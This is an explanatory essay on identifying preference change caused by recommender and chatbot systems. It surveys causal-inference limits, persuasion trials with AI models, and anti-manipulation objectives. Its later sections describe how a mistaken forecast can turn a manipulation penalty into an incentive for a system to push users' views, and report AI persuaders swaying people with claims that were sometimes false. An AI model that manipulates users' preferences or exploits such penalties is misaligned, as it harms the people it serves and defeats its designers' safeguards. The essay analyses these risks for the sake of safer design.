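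Whoever chooses the experiences can speed up this learning or stop it. Suppose a cookery series is worth 2 to a viewer on average and a travel series is worth 4, but the viewer expects 3 from each. A package containing both gives 6 on average, as the viewer expected, so the mistake persists however often they watch it. Watching either series on its own would correct it. Della Lena and colleagues also find cases where a pleasant surprise from an underrated item raises the consumer's estimate of an item they already overrate. A provider who knows neither consumers' true tastes nor their estimates can still slow learning, most effectively by bundling items that are already popular and often consumed together.

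The model is theoretical and does not estimate how common such learning is, but it complicates the objectives against manipulation. If tastes never change, a penalty on changes in taste is zero whether the feed informed the user or misled them. A penalty computed from choices treats both cases as the same shift. An objective that scores everything by the user's initial estimates leaves out whatever the user has learned since.

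If someone keeps seeing an item they turn out to dislike, learning predicts that their estimate of its value will fall, while mere exposure predicts that they will like it more. To tell the two apart, an observer needs to know how much the person enjoyed each item, which a log of choices doesn't record.

### Habit and lasting differences

People who clicked on cooking last week are more likely to click on it this week. Last week's click may have changed them, or they may have liked cooking all along. Heckman calls the first possibility true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence. He illustrates both with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back, and a red ball represents the event, here a click.

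- All urns have the same mix of red and black, and the mix never changes. Past clicks predict nothing.
- The mixes differ between people but never change. Past clicks predict future ones because they show what kind of person someone is.
- All urns start out the same, and each red draw adds more red balls. Clicking makes further clicks likelier.
- All urns start out the same, and after each draw, whatever its colour, some balls are swapped at random. Tastes drift by themselves, so recent clicks predict better than old ones.

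These differences matter for an objective against manipulation because a click caused by the system affects every later choice in the self-filling urn but has no later effect when the mixes are fixed.

Sometimes no amount of data can separate the two. If the self-filling urn instead starts with one ball of each colour, and every draw adds another ball of the colour drawn, the chance of two reds in a row is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=\tfrac13$. In a population where nobody ever changes and people's chances $p$ of drawing red are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of two reds in a row is the average of $p^2$, which is also $\tfrac13$. Every possible history, of any length, has the same probability in both populations. They would differ only if someone forced the first draw to be red. The chance of red on the second draw would then be two thirds in the urn population and one half in the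 population that never changes.

Heckman's own version is easier to identify. If only red draws add balls, and each adds one, then red followed by black has a chance of 1/6, and black followed by red 1/4. Urns with a fixed mix can't produce that asymmetry, so the order of events is informative, but it does not identify the cause. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) describes a test that rejects stable differences between people when order matters, and warns that a rejection could be due to habit, to moods that last from one period to the next, or to people changing type.

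In Heckman's data, roughly 80% of the women aged 45 to 59 worked in either all three years or none, which could reflect strong habit or lasting differences between the women. Once he allowed for unmeasured differences, past work still had some effect on this group, but much less than simpler methods suggested. It had only a weak effect on women aged 30 to 44. The unmeasured differences also faded over time, as in the urn with random swaps, whereas earlier studies had assumed they were permanent. Similarly, a method that ignores lasting differences between users will tend to overstate how much a recommender's past successes changed them.

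Economists have since applied the same distinction to supermarket purchases, to find out whether people stick to a brand from habit or because they prefer it. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) estimates the average effect of a previous purchase without assuming how people's lasting tastes vary across the population. Such an average could help a regulator judge a platform, but a penalty term in an objective requires the effect on each user.

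### Friends who are alike

The user's friends may have taken up cooking too. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from the question parents ask, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might truthfully say yes because Joey's example inspires him, in which case stopping Joey would also stop Ian. But he might also say yes because the two became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because they are both on a bridge that is falling down, and in those cases stopping Joey would not stop Ian.

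In sociology, homophily is the tendency of similar people to become friends, and contagion is the spread of behaviour from one friend to another. Shalizi and Thomas assume that each person has a lasting hidden trait that affects both whom they befriend and how they behave. If Ian and Joey are friends, they are likely to have similar traits, so Joey's past behaviour is evidence about Ian's trait as well as Joey's own. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't remove this connection, and neither does observing the two for longer.

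One proposed way to distinguish influence from shared background uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared background should affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who never influenced one another. The asymmetry that was supposed to indicate influence still appeared in about 77% of 5,000 runs.

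Conversely, copying friends can make it look as if a personal trait affects people's choices. In another simulation, people chose at random between two options and then kept copying their friends, who tended to be like them in a certain trait. After a while the trait predicted the choice, although it had no effect on it. In the run shown, the association later reversed.

A researcher who measured every trait behind either the friendships or the behaviour could separate the two effects. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), this is generally impossible without very rich data and close control over how they are collected. Shalizi and Thomas note that even a study that matched users of a messaging service on 46 characteristics could not rule out an unmeasured one.

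Estimating how much friends influence a user is not enough to tell whether a recommender changed the user's preferences. If friends drew the user into cooking, the change might have happened without the recommender, or the recommender might have changed the friends first. The preferences the user would have had without the system therefore depend on whether we assume the friends also went without it.

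### Logs that reflect the recommender's own choices

A recommender matches items to people by similarity, much as people choose friends, which makes it hard to tell whether the feed changed a preference or only anticipated the change. Suppose 100 users all pick cooking 60% of the time, and half of them are about to take it up as a hobby, which will raise their figure to 80% whatever they see. A good recommender detects early signs of this and fills only those users' feeds with cooking. The log then shows a rise of 20 points among users who got the cooking feed and no rise among the others, though the feed had no effect. If the recommender always does this, no user who is about to take up cooking gets an ordinary feed, so the log contains nobody to compare them with. Varying the feed at random would break the link between users' upcoming changes and what they are shown, which is the main reason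 for running experiments.

Research on recommender systems has found related problems even when preferences are assumed to be fixed. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) varies how often certain items appear and which items they compete with, and finds that either can affect the preferences a choice model infers. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) treats a user's preferences as produced jointly by personal traits and hidden circumstances. Several versions of that process fit the same logged interactions equally well but can make different predictions when conditions change.

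Logs may also omit most of what people saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examined 11,440 clicks on a news recommender, all from days for which it had the user's list of recommendations. Only 11.29% of the clicks were on an article from that day's list, compared with 9.13% for lists of the same size drawn from the pool of candidates. The platform also stored only users' current stated preferences, with no record of when they had changed. On such a platform, Carroll and colleagues' method would attribute changes in preferences to slates that had little to do with what people read.

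### People who plan ahead

Some users know that their clicks train the feed. Such a user might click on a cooking video they don't much want today in order to get better ones next week. Economists call models of this kind dynamic discrete choice models. The total value $V_i$ of an option $i$ is its immediate utility $u_i$ plus the value of what it leads to, multiplied by a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

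$$V_i=u_i+\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the best choices from next period on}\mid i]$$

Choices depend on the difference in total value. For the user who picks cooking 60% of the time, cooking has an advantage of 0.41 in total value. If the user ignores the future, they enjoy cooking more than the news by 0.41. If $\delta$ is 0.9 and they expect a click on cooking to make the next period better by 1, the difference in immediate utility is $0.41-0.9=-0.49$, so they enjoy the news more.

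*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that choices determine a person's utilities only once the researcher has fixed the discount factor, the probability distribution of the random part of each choice, and the utility of one reference option both now and in the future. Whatever values the researcher assumes for these, some set of utilities reproduces the choices exactly, so the fit can't reveal a wrong assumption. For any model of someone who plans ahead, there is a model of a short-sighted person who behaves identically. This holds even though the paper assumes that people forecast the future correctly and, at first, that the researcher observes every lasting feature of their circumstances. So the user's move from 60% to 80% could mean that they had started to think further ahead, or to expect more from the feed.

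Some inference is still possible. Once the discount factor and the random part are settled, choices determine the difference in value between two plans: picking cooking now and the reference option next time, or picking the reference option both times. Magnac and Thesmar also show how to estimate the discount factor from two situations in which that difference is the same but the prospects differ. If people behave differently in the two, the future must matter to them. Abbring and Daljord (2020) found that, contrary to common intuition, restrictions of this general kind may leave more than one possible discount factor, though researchers can check the restrictions' consequences against the choices.

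Hidden differences between people make it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. If the population contains two types that the researcher can't tell apart, almost any behaviour by one type fits the data, as long as the other type makes up the difference in the totals. Magnac and Thesmar recover the utilities by assuming that the types differ by a constant amount and that the difference eventually stops mattering. They must also know the discount factor and the share of each type. These are strong assumptions to make about how people respond to a feed.

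A penalty computed from the user's true preferences would differ greatly depending on what explains the rise from 60% to 80%. The table gives the penalty each time the user picks cooking, under the two kinds of safe shift that Carroll and colleagues use. It assumes that the friends would have had the same effect without the recommender.

| What happened during the month | Initial preferences as safe | Natural drift as safe |
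|---|---|---|
| The feed made the user like cooking more | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The feed made the user more decisive | 0 | 0 |
| The feed taught the user how enjoyable the videos are | 0 | 0 |
| The user was taking up cooking anyway | 0.98 | 0 |
| Friends drew the user into cooking | 0.98 | 0 |
| The user began to click with next week's feed in mind | 0 | 0 |

A system that sees only the clicks, assumes constant decisiveness and takes initial preferences as safe would charge 0.98 in every row.

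### When initial preferences can be recovered

With enough assumptions, one can work backwards from behaviour to the preferences someone started with, even if every observation changes them. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's taste $p_t$ and each item $q_t$ as arrows of length 1. The user's rating of an item is the affinity $p_t^{\top}q_t$, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, the taste becomes

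$$p_{t+1}\;\propto\;p_t+\eta\,(p_t^{\top}q_t)\,q_t$$

rescaled to length 1. The step size $\eta$ sets how far one item can move someone. Users move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and stronger reactions move them further.

If the recommender keeps showing the same item, the affinity $a_t$ follows a simple recursion:

$$\frac{1}{a_{t+1}^{2}}-1=\frac{1}{(1+\eta)^2}\left(\frac{1}{a_t^{2}}-1\right)$$

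With $\eta=0.5$, the bracket shrinks by a factor of 2.25 at each step. If a user starts with an affinity of 0.30, five repeats shrink the bracket from 10.1 to about 0.18 and raise the affinity to 0.43, 0.58, 0.73, 0.85 and finally 0.92. A user who starts at −0.30 falls to −0.92 over the same five repeats. A recommender can therefore earn nearly perfect ratings by repeating any item the user likes even slightly, without learning much about the user.

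A designer can also use the same recursion to work out a user's starting preference from a later rating. If the designer knows that $\eta$ is 0.5, a rating of 0.92 after five repeats implies that the user started at 0.30. If $\eta$ were 0.25, the same rating would imply a start of 0.62, and if tastes never moved, 0.92.

Repeatedly showing a user one item reveals only how they feel about that item. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the items shown span the preference space, leaving no direction out, the ratings determine the user's initial preferences locally. This means that no slightly different initial preferences would have produced the same ratings, though very different ones might have. The theorem also assumes exact ratings, and Dean and Morgenstern leave a method for noisy ratings to later work.

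The designer has to know the update rule, the step size and the description of every item. If exact ratings are available from the start, the designer can infer the step size from them. For example, if a user rates the same item 0.30 and then 0.43, the step size must be about 0.5. This works because each rating equals the user's affinity for the item, on a scale that never changes. Clicks also depend on decisiveness, so the ambiguity in the example of 60% and 80% returns. The rule also excludes drift without recommendations and influence from friends. Dean and Morgenstern suggest allowing such drift and separating observable behaviour from true preferences, which would bring back much of the ambiguity that their assumptions remove.

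Dean and Morgenstern use the model to design a recommender that leaves tastes where they were. It picks at random between items whose effects on taste cancel out, because always showing the closest available item would slowly move the user's taste to that item. Suppose a user's taste points due north and the platform has items pointing 30 degrees to either side. Showing each half the time keeps the taste near north, while showing only one would turn it by 30 degrees. Dean and Morgenstern prove that tastes settle at the intended point with high probability if the items are varied enough, the user starts within 45 degrees of that point, and each recommendation moves tastes by a smaller step than the one before (with further conditions on how quickly the steps shrink). If the step size stays constant, tastes keep wandering around the point.

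The policy draws the user's taste towards whatever point the designer has chosen, so a recommender built to leave the user unchanged needs an accurate estimate of their initial taste. If the estimate is off by ten degrees, the recommender will turn their taste by about ten degrees.

### Preferences that take shape when someone asks

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, users have a definite taste before the first rating, and each rating changes it. Many psychologists doubt that people have such definite preferences in advance. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for it. For example, they view a medical treatment more favourably when it is described by its survival rate than by its death rate. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Some researchers model the effects of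 question order with mathematics from quantum theory. In these models, a preference has no definite value until a question produces one. Choosing can also change what people want, often making them value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less.

On this view, there may be no fact about what the user wanted before the first recommendation, in which case better data couldn't reveal it. Carroll and colleagues' method assumes that such preferences exist, which they list as a limitation.

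Inconsistent answers are also compatible with a stable taste that the person is still discovering. Della Lena and colleagues describe a consumer who has fixed tastes but shows similar inconsistencies, because the value they infer for one item depends on what they experienced with it. *Constructive Alignment* also reports that choices change preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain, and that people's broad values are fairly persistent. The objection is strongest for new products and unfamiliar topics, where a recommender can probably also influence people most.

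A designer could estimate how a person would have answered a particular question, asked in a particular way, if the system had done nothing. This is a more modest target than a hidden preference, and it is reasonable even if the question helps to create the answer. But the designer has to choose the question, and different questions give different baselines. Suppose that on the same day a user picks cooking 60% of the time from a row of thumbnails but asks for it 70% of the time in a search box. The gap is 0.44 in log-odds. An estimated shift of 0.3 between two months would be smaller than this effect of changing the question, while a shift of 0.98 would be well above it. An assistant that words its own questions has a further advantage, because it can help to create the preferences that determine its score.

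## Testing a model against preferences nobody can observe

Someone who fits a preference-dynamics model and reports that it works could mean any of three things:

- It predicts choices. Given a user's history and a new list of items, it assigns the right probabilities to what they will pick.
- It predicts average effects. If the platform switched to a new policy, users' choices or survey answers would shift on average by as much as the model forecasts.
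- It gives correct individual baselines. Its estimate of what this particular user would have wanted without the system is right.

Many of the objectives against manipulation need individual baselines, but a model's predictions of people's choices are by far the easiest part of it to test. The designer holds back some records during training and compares them with the model's predictions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences have no ground truth, but suggest that predicting behaviour well can give some confidence in the model.

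Their own simulation gives reason to limit this confidence. The learned model predicted almost as well as the oracle, but when it evaluated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, it missed more than half of the shift that a penalty should detect. Total engagement was 8.58 higher under users' actual preferences than under the preferences they would have had with random recommendations, but the model estimated a difference of 3.53. For the penalised recommender, it estimated a difference of 1.54 when the true difference was 0.71.

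Testing a forecast of average effects requires a randomised trial. The platform randomly assigns users to the old or the new policy, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start, and later compares them. The test is strict only if the designer writes down the forecast before the trial and builds the model without any data from the new policy.

No trial directly tests an individual baseline, because each person lives only one history.

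### What averages reveal about individuals

Suppose 40% of people hold a particular view after a month with a new feed, compared with 25% of a randomly chosen group who kept the old one. The feed raised the share by 15 points. How many people did it move to the view?

Suppose that, of 100 people, $a$ would hold the view with either feed. Then $40-a$ would hold it only with the new feed, and $25-a$ only with the old one. The trial gives the same averages for any $a$ from 0 to 25, so the new feed could have moved anywhere from 15 to 40 people to the view. If it moved 40, it also moved 25 away from it.

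Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general rule. Write $y_x$ for the event that a person holds the view with the new feed and $y'_{x'}$ for the event that they do not hold it with the old one. Then

$$\max[0,\;P(y_x)-P(y_{x'})]\;\le\;P(y_x,\,y'_{x'})\;\le\;\min[P(y_x),\;P(y'_{x'})]$$

which here gives 0.15 at the bottom and the smaller of 0.40 and 0.75 at the top. These bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions. One possible assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the new feed never puts anyone off the view. The share is then exactly 15%. But some people react against a message, so monotonicity is a risky assumption about persuasion.

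By the same reasoning, if someone holds the view after a month with the new feed, the probability that the feed caused it is between 37.5% (15/40) and 100%. Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often accepted a doubling of risk as proof that an exposure probably caused a harm. Their bound supports this as a conservative rule when nothing confounds the comparison. In the example, the risk ratio is only 1.6, so the trial cannot establish that the feed probably caused any given user's view.

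More information about people narrows the range. Suppose the platform asks everyone which feed they would choose, then assigns feeds at random regardless of the answers. Of every 100 people, 40 would have chosen the new feed. In this group, 35 would hold the view with the new feed and 20 with the old one, so the feed moved between 15 and 20 of them. Of the other 60, five would hold the view with the new feed and five with the old one, so it moved between 0 and 5. The overall range shrinks from 15–40% to 15–25%. Tian and Pearl narrow the range in this way by combining a trial with records of what people do when they choose for themselves. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower bounds from other measured characteristics, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so from partial knowledge of what causes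 what.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used almost exactly this design in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a chatbot or a stranger, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. By Tian and Pearl's formula, between 24.6% and 54.5% of people were swayed towards the kind of partner they had just talked to. This range doesn't account for the uncertainty from imperfect randomisation: anyone who waited three minutes without a human match went to the chatbot, and Shi and colleagues excluded more people from the human group.

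### Why experiments cannot identify path-specific effects

Farquhar and colleagues say that no experiment can measure path-specific effects beyond a single step, relying on a theorem from *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005). The proof uses two models that give the same results in every possible experiment but have different path-specific effects.

The two models can be applied to a subscription service that is considering a new feed. Some people visit the service daily and others don't, and the feed can change who does.

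| | Visits daily with the ordinary feed | Visits daily with the new feed |
|---|---|---|
| **Population A** | | |
| One third | No | Yes |
| Two thirds | Yes | No |
| **Population B** | | |
| One third | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No |
| One third | No | No |

In both populations, two thirds of people visit daily with the ordinary feed and one third with the new one. Daily visitors develop a taste for cooking videos, and nobody else does. People keep their subscription if they visit daily or like cooking videos, and half of the rest keep it because they forget to cancel. The ordinary feed therefore retains 83% of subscribers and the new feed 67% in both populations. Forcing people to visit daily, or giving them a taste for cooking videos, would also produce the same results in both populations.

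The path-specific objective combines the visits people make with the new feed and the tastes they would have had with the ordinary one. In population A, everyone then has either the habit or the taste, so retention is 100%. In population B, a third of people have neither, and half of those cancel, so retention is 83%. The new feed therefore scores 17 points higher than the ordinary one in population A and the same in population B, and the service cannot find out by experiment which population it has.

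The problem is that daily visits must take two values at once. On the direct route to the subscription, they take the value they would have with the new feed, and on the route through tastes, the value they would have with the ordinary one. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness. They prove that an effect is not identifiable when the action affects some variable by a route that counts, and that variable then affects the outcome both by a route that counts and by one that doesn't. In Farquhar and colleagues' diagram, the witness is the ordinary state after the first step, which affects both rewards directly and later preferences. With a single step, this state has no time to affect preferences, so the problem doesn't arise. Experiments can then identify the effect as long as no hidden factor affects two of the variables.

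This is a strong result because it holds even if the researcher can run every experiment on the variables in the model, including setting someone's preferences at will, which real experimenters can't do.

In a model with four routes from a treatment to an outcome, *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) identifies the effects along the two routes that avoid the witness. It does not identify the separate effects along the two routes that pass through the witness, but its formulas do determine their sum. For the subscription service, the total effect through visits is a loss of 17 points in both populations. In population A, this combines a gain of 17 points from visiting itself with a loss of 33 from changed tastes. In population B, the whole loss comes from changed tastes.

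There are several ways to get a number anyway:

- One can bound it. Between none and a third of people lack both the habit and the taste, so the path-specific retention is between 83% and 100%. The two populations are the extremes.
- One can assume monotonicity. If the new feed never makes anyone visit more, the figure is 83%.
- One can assume independence between the two imagined worlds, as though each person's visits with one feed had nothing to do with their visits with the other. Then $\tfrac23\times\tfrac13=\tfrac29$ of people have neither habit nor taste, half of them cancel, and retention is 89%. That is wrong for both populations.
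- One can assume a linear model, in which effects simply add up and only averages matter. Avin and colleagues note that the problem then disappears, but the choice models in this field are not linear.

*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) assumes independence between worlds to identify related quantities. Such assumptions are hard to defend for real people, since someone who visits daily when shown one feed would probably visit often if shown another. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these assumptions can hold in a simulated environment, where the programmer decides what stays the same when a simulated user goes through a second history.

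The service could instead change the objective. Avin and colleagues show that every identifiable effect is equivalent to one defined by cutting only arrows that leave the action. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) similarly proves that a path-specific quantity is identifiable exactly when the matching intervention on an expanded causal diagram is. The service could therefore choose an objective that ignores every effect the feed has through visits. But the system would then get no reward for bringing people back through good service, which Farquhar and colleagues wanted to allow.

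### Holdout groups, withdrawal and surveys

The available checks differ in which of the three claims they can support.

| Check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records | Choice predictions under past policies | Effects of other policies |
| Randomised holdout group | Average effect of a policy that has run | Which users changed because of it |
| Withdrawing a platform | Average drift from now on without it | What users were like before they joined |
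| Repeated surveys | Average change in stated preferences | The cause, unless the groups are random |
| Later endorsement | The changed person's opinion of the change | The opinion they would otherwise have had |
| Simulator with known truth | All three claims, for simulated people | Whether real people are similar |

A holdout group is a random set of users who stay on an old or random policy while everyone else gets the new one. It is the most direct test of a forecast about average effects, and a group given random recommendations would supply the safe shift that Carroll and colleagues use. But holdout users may have friends on the new policy, so some of its influence can reach them and affect the comparison. The test also measures choices or answers, so it cannot distinguish stronger preferences from more decisive users.

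Withdrawing a platform gives something closer to "doing nothing". In the best-known example, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Carroll and colleagues cite this study as evidence that recommenders affect beliefs. The participants became less politically polarised but knew less about the news, and they kept using Facebook less after the experiment. A much larger follow-up before the 2020 election, which also covered Instagram, found effects on polarisation close to zero. A model fitted to the first result would have overestimated the second, so even a well-run withdrawal experiment may not predict what happens in another year.

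Such experiments can estimate a quantity that Farquhar and colleagues' baseline needs and ordinary logs don't contain. In Bob's case, the system's best action depended on the probability that he would still be a conspiracy theorist after a step without it. Researchers could estimate that probability by withdrawing the system from many people like him and measuring the share who remained conspiracy theorists. This would not reveal what Bob believed before he joined, which the natural-shifts objective requires. The "no platform" condition also includes whatever people do with the time they save.

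Repeated surveys can measure things that clicks don't show. Shi and colleagues asked people before and after the conversation how supportive they thought an AI would be. Afterwards, people who had wanted a human but got the chatbot rated its emotional support as highly as people who had wanted a chatbot rated it beforehand. This is consistent with people having learned something about chatbots while their underlying tastes stayed the same. If so, a penalty that treated the whole shift as induced preference change would partly penalize informing people.

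In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those told to discuss personal topics, the share who would choose AI for personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those given non-personal topics, the share who would choose AI went from 20.2% to 19.0%. The two groups' shares choosing AI were already 11 points apart at the start, which is surprising for random assignment, but the groups still differed at the end after the researchers adjusted for initial preferences. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study shows the effect of what people talked about but can't show how using ChatGPT compares with not using it.

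One can also ask people later whether they are glad their preferences changed. This can expose influence they regret, but their approval doesn't show that the influence was legitimate, because the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. People are also poor judges of how they were persuaded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. A random control group could judge the change without having been influenced by the system, but their average opinion is still not Bob's.

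### Persuasion trials that a model should reproduce

Several large trials have measured how conversations with AI change people's views. The trials are mostly about politics rather than tastes in videos, but any model of how a chatbot influences its users should be able to predict results like these.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, one version of GPT-4o moved people 8.6 points towards its side, and a later version moved them 11.8. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later,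 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

The 2026 experiments compared AI with expert human persuaders, including world champion debaters, and had 6,923 participants. AI moved people about 14 points, while the debaters moved them 8 to 10, depending on whether the debaters had been coached. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. The researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, and 2,782 responded. Among them, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

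Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a trial by Lin and colleagues with over 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him, and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later, and that effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure reached double digits. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns, as Nature Asia cautions.

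Not every effect fades like this. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation made people score higher on a measure of intellectual humility, and the whole effect remained two weeks later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found a larger effect on moral judgements after two weeks than immediately after the conversation, but the study had only about 50 participants and the two-week result was barely statistically significant.

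| Trial | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Political issues, 2025 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 8.6 or 11.8 points, by version of GPT-4o | 36–42% left after one month |
| US presidential election (Science News) | About 2.3 to 4 points among opponents | About a third left after one month |
| AI against experts, attitudes, 2026 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points among those who answered again | 1.9 points after a median of 10 months |
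| AI against experts, donations, 2026 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 21 pence more out of a £1 bonus | Not detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Intellectual humility (*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*) | 0.187 on the study's scale | 0.187 after two weeks |

The timing of the political results rules out some simple models. If an effect shrank by the same fraction every month and 42% remained after the first, almost nothing would remain after ten. For 14% to remain after ten months, as in the 2026 experiments, about 82% would have to remain after one. Curmei and colleagues' adaptation rule assumes such a constant rate, so it can't fit both results. A model in which most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts would fit better. The comparison is rough, because the trials used different AI models and issues.

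A second pattern is hard to reconcile with models that derive behaviour from attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

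With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. A choice model could also explain part of the pattern. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mostly from supporters, who may have needed only a small push. Still, anyone who uses a fixed choice model to infer preference shifts from behaviour should check the model against data of this kind. If an AI can get people to act without changing how much they support the cause, they will infer a shift in preferences that did not happen.

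### Testing simulated participants

A language model simulating a person could, in principle, supply the missing second history if it were given the person's record up to the day they joined the platform and asked what they would want now if they had never joined. Whether to believe its answer depends on which tests such simulations have passed, and so far they have done worse on harder tests. Digital twins were better at predicting people's answers to other questions than at reproducing experimental effects. Moore and colleagues' structured simulator barely beat a prediction taken from another participant when predicting how an individual's beliefs would change.

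The 2025 persuasion trials are more encouraging. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's beliefs would change at each turn. They then had the persuading AI draft at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive with new participants in a randomised trial. The average gain for the leading commercial models was only 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to make much difference. The predictor had therefore learned something about which replies change minds on average. The experiment did not test whether the predictor could tell what a given person would have believed without the conversation.

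The trials also suggest how a simulated participant should behave. In the 2026 comparison with experts, the number of factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. Moore and colleagues' ordinary simulated people would probably not reproduce this, because repetition swayed them more than argument did. A simulated participant should also forget most of a political argument within months, and should sometimes sign a petition without supporting the cause any more than before.

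In a fair test, researchers would record the simulation's forecasts before anyone runs the trial, because a language model may have been trained on the published results of older trials. The trial would include at least one strategy that the simulation has no data on, and a follow-up months later. Even if a simulation matched every average, the share of people who changed their minds because of the feed could still be anywhere within Tian and Pearl's bounds. Two simulations could pass with identical scores even if the feed changes the minds of 15% of people in one and 40% in the other.

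## What a wrong model does to each objective

No test can fully confirm a model of someone's preferences, so a designer has to plan for the model being partly wrong. The harm an error does depends on which part of the objective it affects, so the same mistaken forecast can lead one system to manipulate a person and another only to recommend things they don't like.

### A penalty that rewards pushing

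Suppose a single number describes how far someone leans towards a political view. Left alone for a year, this person would move by 0.3, but the designer's model predicts 0.8. The system's penalty is the distance between the person's actual shift and the predicted one.

| What the system does | Actual shift | Penalty if the forecast is 0.8 | Penalty if the forecast is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
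| Pushes them by a further 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

The wrong forecast reverses the penalty, so the safeguard itself creates an incentive to influence the person, even for a system that would otherwise gain nothing from changing their views. Giving the penalty more weight strengthens this incentive. At ten times the weight, the penalty for leaving the person alone is 5.

Underestimating how much a person would have changed has a less obvious effect. If the person would have moved by 0.8 and the model predicts 0.3, the system avoids the penalty by holding them back. Someone who was about to change their mind by reading widely would get a feed that kept them from doing so. An observer looking for signs of manipulation would see only that the person's views had changed little.

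The penalty depends on how the actual shift is estimated. If the same model predicts what will happen with and without the system, it predicts 0.8 for a person left alone in both calculations, so the errors cancel and doing nothing incurs no penalty. The errors no longer cancel when the actual shift comes from a survey or a separate model. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 design uses separate networks to estimate preferences under the new policy and under the safe one, so their errors may not match. A shared model can also be wrong about how people respond to the system. If it predicts that a month of conspiracy videos will move someone by 0.1 when they really move by 0.4, the penalty misses three quarters of the influence.

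The stricter rule from 2024, which prohibits any departure from natural drift, has the same weakness. If the designer compares measured shifts with a forecast of 0.8, a system that does nothing breaks the rule, and one that pushes preferences by 0.5 satisfies it.

### Serving a person who does not exist

A counterfactual objective instead uses the mistaken forecast to score every item as a person at 0.8 would, whatever happens to the real person. Moving the real person from 0.3 to 0.8 doesn't change those scores, so the system gains nothing by it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their estimates of baseline preferences will sometimes be inaccurate, but point out that all three of their approximations still remove the incentive, because none of the estimates depends on the system's action.

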